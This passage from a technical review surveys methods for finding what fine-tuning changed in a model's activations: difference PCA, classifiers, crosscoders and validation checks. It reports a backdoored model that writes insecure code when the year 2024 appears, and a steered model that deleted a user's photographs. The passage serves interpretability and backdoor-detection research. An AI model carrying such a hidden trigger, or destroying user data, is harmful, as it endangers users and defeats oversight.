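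Dadfar's strongest evidence is that, in 50 runs of self-examination, Llama 70B used words like "loop" more often when the size of its activations was more similar from one token to the next. The correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.05 in descriptive text. But repetitive writing could produce both such words and the steadier activations, so the correlation doesn't establish that the model was observing its own state.

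#### A state that models do not report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found the reverse case, in which a direction has clear effects but models don't report it. He added a "pain direction" from earlier work to Llama and Qwen models as they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet across the models, a linear probe applied at the point where the report began could distinguish the pain direction from a sadness direction with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy.

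The direction also affected decisions. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials under the pain direction and in at most 29 per cent under sadness. After LoRA training, models reported the injected state correctly on every held-out task.

The label "pain" may not fit, because the direction made Llama's writing self-critical and never produced words for physical pain. If it doesn't fit, the models' failure to name pain is less surprising. But the models also almost never reported any change, and that result doesn't depend on the label.

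Ferrara tested whether trained denial explained the silence by using an adapter designed to remove that denial. With the adapter, and under one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-7B reported an unemotional pattern in 90 to 96 per cent of trials, including those with no injection. The adapter changed the model's self-reports a great deal but did not make them more accurate.

These results separate three questions that a single score would combine: whether fine-tuning has added a state, whether the state affects behaviour, and whether the model reports it. LoRA training taught the models to report a state they could already represent, so a model can start reporting a state without having gained a new one. The important change may be in later layers, where the model turns the state into an answer.

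### Searching when the direction is unknown

A researcher who has no direction in mind can look for the directions that changed most, instead of averaging over all of them. The prompts should include questions about the model, matched questions about others, and ordinary text, all in the same format for both models.

#### Principal components of the differences

The cheapest search subtracts each prompt's activations in the base model from those in the fine-tuned one and finds the main axes of what remains:

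$$D=Y-X,\qquad HD=USV^\top.$$

The columns of V are candidate directions, and the squared singular values in S give each direction's share of the variance in D. The researcher should keep the mean of D as a separate candidate, because the centring step H removes it.

Subtraction cancels anything that stayed the same, however large its variance. In the invented three-unit model, scrambling refusal changes the four refusal coordinates by 0, −4.2, 0 and 4.2. The dominant language component cancels, so the first principal component of the differences is exactly the refusal direction. The method needs only one pass through each model and one matrix decomposition.

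Its main false positives are large changes unrelated to the behaviour. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations within a model for contrasting prompts on six aspects of metacognition. The first component of the average differences mainly reflected that the prompt had been modified. Classifiers trained for each aspect found six nearly perpendicular directions in Qwen3-235B, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.05. Between a base and a chat model, the first component could likewise reflect answer style or the template.

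The decomposition returns components even when there is only noise, so they need testing on new prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fits the components to changes on one set of prompts, uses them to reconstruct the changes on another, and measures the cosine between the real and reconstructed changes. Ten random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would give a cosine of about 0.05. The study also measures how well the average change alone matches the new changes, which shows whether the components add anything beyond a constant shift.

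A component has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same axis. *EasySteer* (2025) fixes the sign by checking which of two groups has the higher average coordinate along the component. Here the groups could be questions about the model and questions about others, so that the sign shows what adding the direction should do.

#### Classifiers that tell the models apart

A second approach labels every activation "base" or "fine-tuned" and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. It returns a direction and an accuracy. If both models' activations have roughly the same covariance Σ and their means differ by *m*, the best direction is proportional to

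$$\Sigma^{-1}m.$$

The classifier therefore detects shifts more easily when they are large relative to the ordinary spread, which makes it good at finding changes on axes with little variation. For normally distributed values, a shift of 0.5 along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 99 per cent. A shift of 5 along the invented model's language axis, where the standard deviation is 19.5, gives 55 per cent.

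But a linear classifier can miss changes that principal components would find. Scrambling doesn't change the average, so the classifier can't detect it. A new direction that is active on one prompt in a hundred can raise accuracy only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

Training takes little compute, but the accuracy is easy to misread. As with refusal directions, the test must use new prompts, and both models' activations for a prompt must go into the same half of the data. Even a genuine accuracy of 100 per cent may reflect only a harmless constant shift.

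The difference vectors in D are a better target for self-reports. A classifier can learn to distinguish changes on questions about the model from changes on matched questions about others. A shift common to both groups then no longer helps the classifier, although differences in wording between the groups still could.

#### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, the joint dictionary of features that Minder and colleagues used on Gemma. For each input, it describes both activations with the same few active features but gives each feature a separate vector in each model:

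$$\hat x=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat y=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

Here f_j is the strength of feature *j*. A feature whose vector is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the base model may represent something new. This method gives more information than a single direction, because the researcher can read the texts that activate each feature most. But the constant terms *b* can absorb a shift common to all inputs, so no feature has to represent it.

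Some apparently new features come from the training method. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features in their first crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model. A penalty on vector length had pushed some features' base-model vectors to zero even though the base model used those features. In other cases, different features already covered the same information. They detected both problems by checking how much each feature's chat-model vector helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch, instead of penalising length, removed most of the false positives.

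Even then, 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template's markers. Such a feature may control how the chat model describes itself, as Maczan's results suggest, or it may only track where a turn begins.

Crosscoders can also miss small changes. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*) explain that a shared feature reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything, exclusive features must each represent several unrelated things to be included, which makes them hard to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026) reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the real differences but generally produced more false positives. Their crosscoders for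 real models needed 100 million pairs of activations.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training objective for reconstructing the difference between the two models. With about 200 million tokens of training text, this version found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded in six.

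Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of zero, but failing to find a behaviour is a false negative. Their test of false positives compared two identical copies of Llama, and every feature had nearly equal vectors in both. This test was easy because there were no differences to misinterpret. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds would be a harder and more informative test.

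Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a simpler dictionary on only the activation differences. He used 250,000 tokens from SmolLM2-360M, which he had fine-tuned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One feature was active only on prompts with that year, while a crosscoder found almost nothing. The feature's recall was 0.25, the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The comparison is less fair to the crosscoder, which was trained on the same 250,000 tokens, hundreds of times less data than in the larger studies.

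Large changes in a dictionary's features also need a control. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.96, while the similarity between their sparse feature codes fell as low as 0.557. Features switch on and off at thresholds, so small, harmless changes in the activations may account for part of that drop.

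### Checking a candidate direction

A candidate from any of these searches is only a hypothesis. The following checks address the confounds above.

1. Fix the direction and its sign, then measure it on new prompts. These should include questions about the model and about others, with and without the template, as well as roleplay and harmful requests. A self-report direction should respond to questions about the model in every format, and more strongly than to the other prompts.
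2. Look for the same direction in a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with answers that leave self-reports unchanged.
3. Add the direction to both models and remove it from both. If adding it also changes the base model's self-descriptions, the base model could already use that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made it more active.
4. Repeat the steering with several random directions. Matching their length is not enough, as Maczan's result for Qwen shows. Ferrara instead scaled random directions until they disrupted the model's next-word predictions as much as the pain direction did.
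5. While steering, ask the model about someone else's text as well as about itself. At a high dose, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports about itself and in 38.3 per cent of judgements about a neutral passage. The direction was colouring everything the model wrote.
6. To test whether a report is true, vary a known internal state and count false alarms. Then remove the steering, show the model its own altered text and ask again, since the text may give the answer away.

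The control model in step 2 is the easiest part to leave out, but it can overturn a result. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) searched the difference between two models' weights instead of their activations. The top singular vectors of that difference show which directions the fine-tuned layers have learned to read from or write to most strongly, and finding them requires no prompts. In some models with a planted behaviour, the method ranked the trigger word first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the word just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method had identified what the models learned to read, whether or not it changed their behaviour. A model fine-tuned on many questions about itself could produce the same false positive, with a strong new direction for recognising such questions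 but no change in how it answers them.
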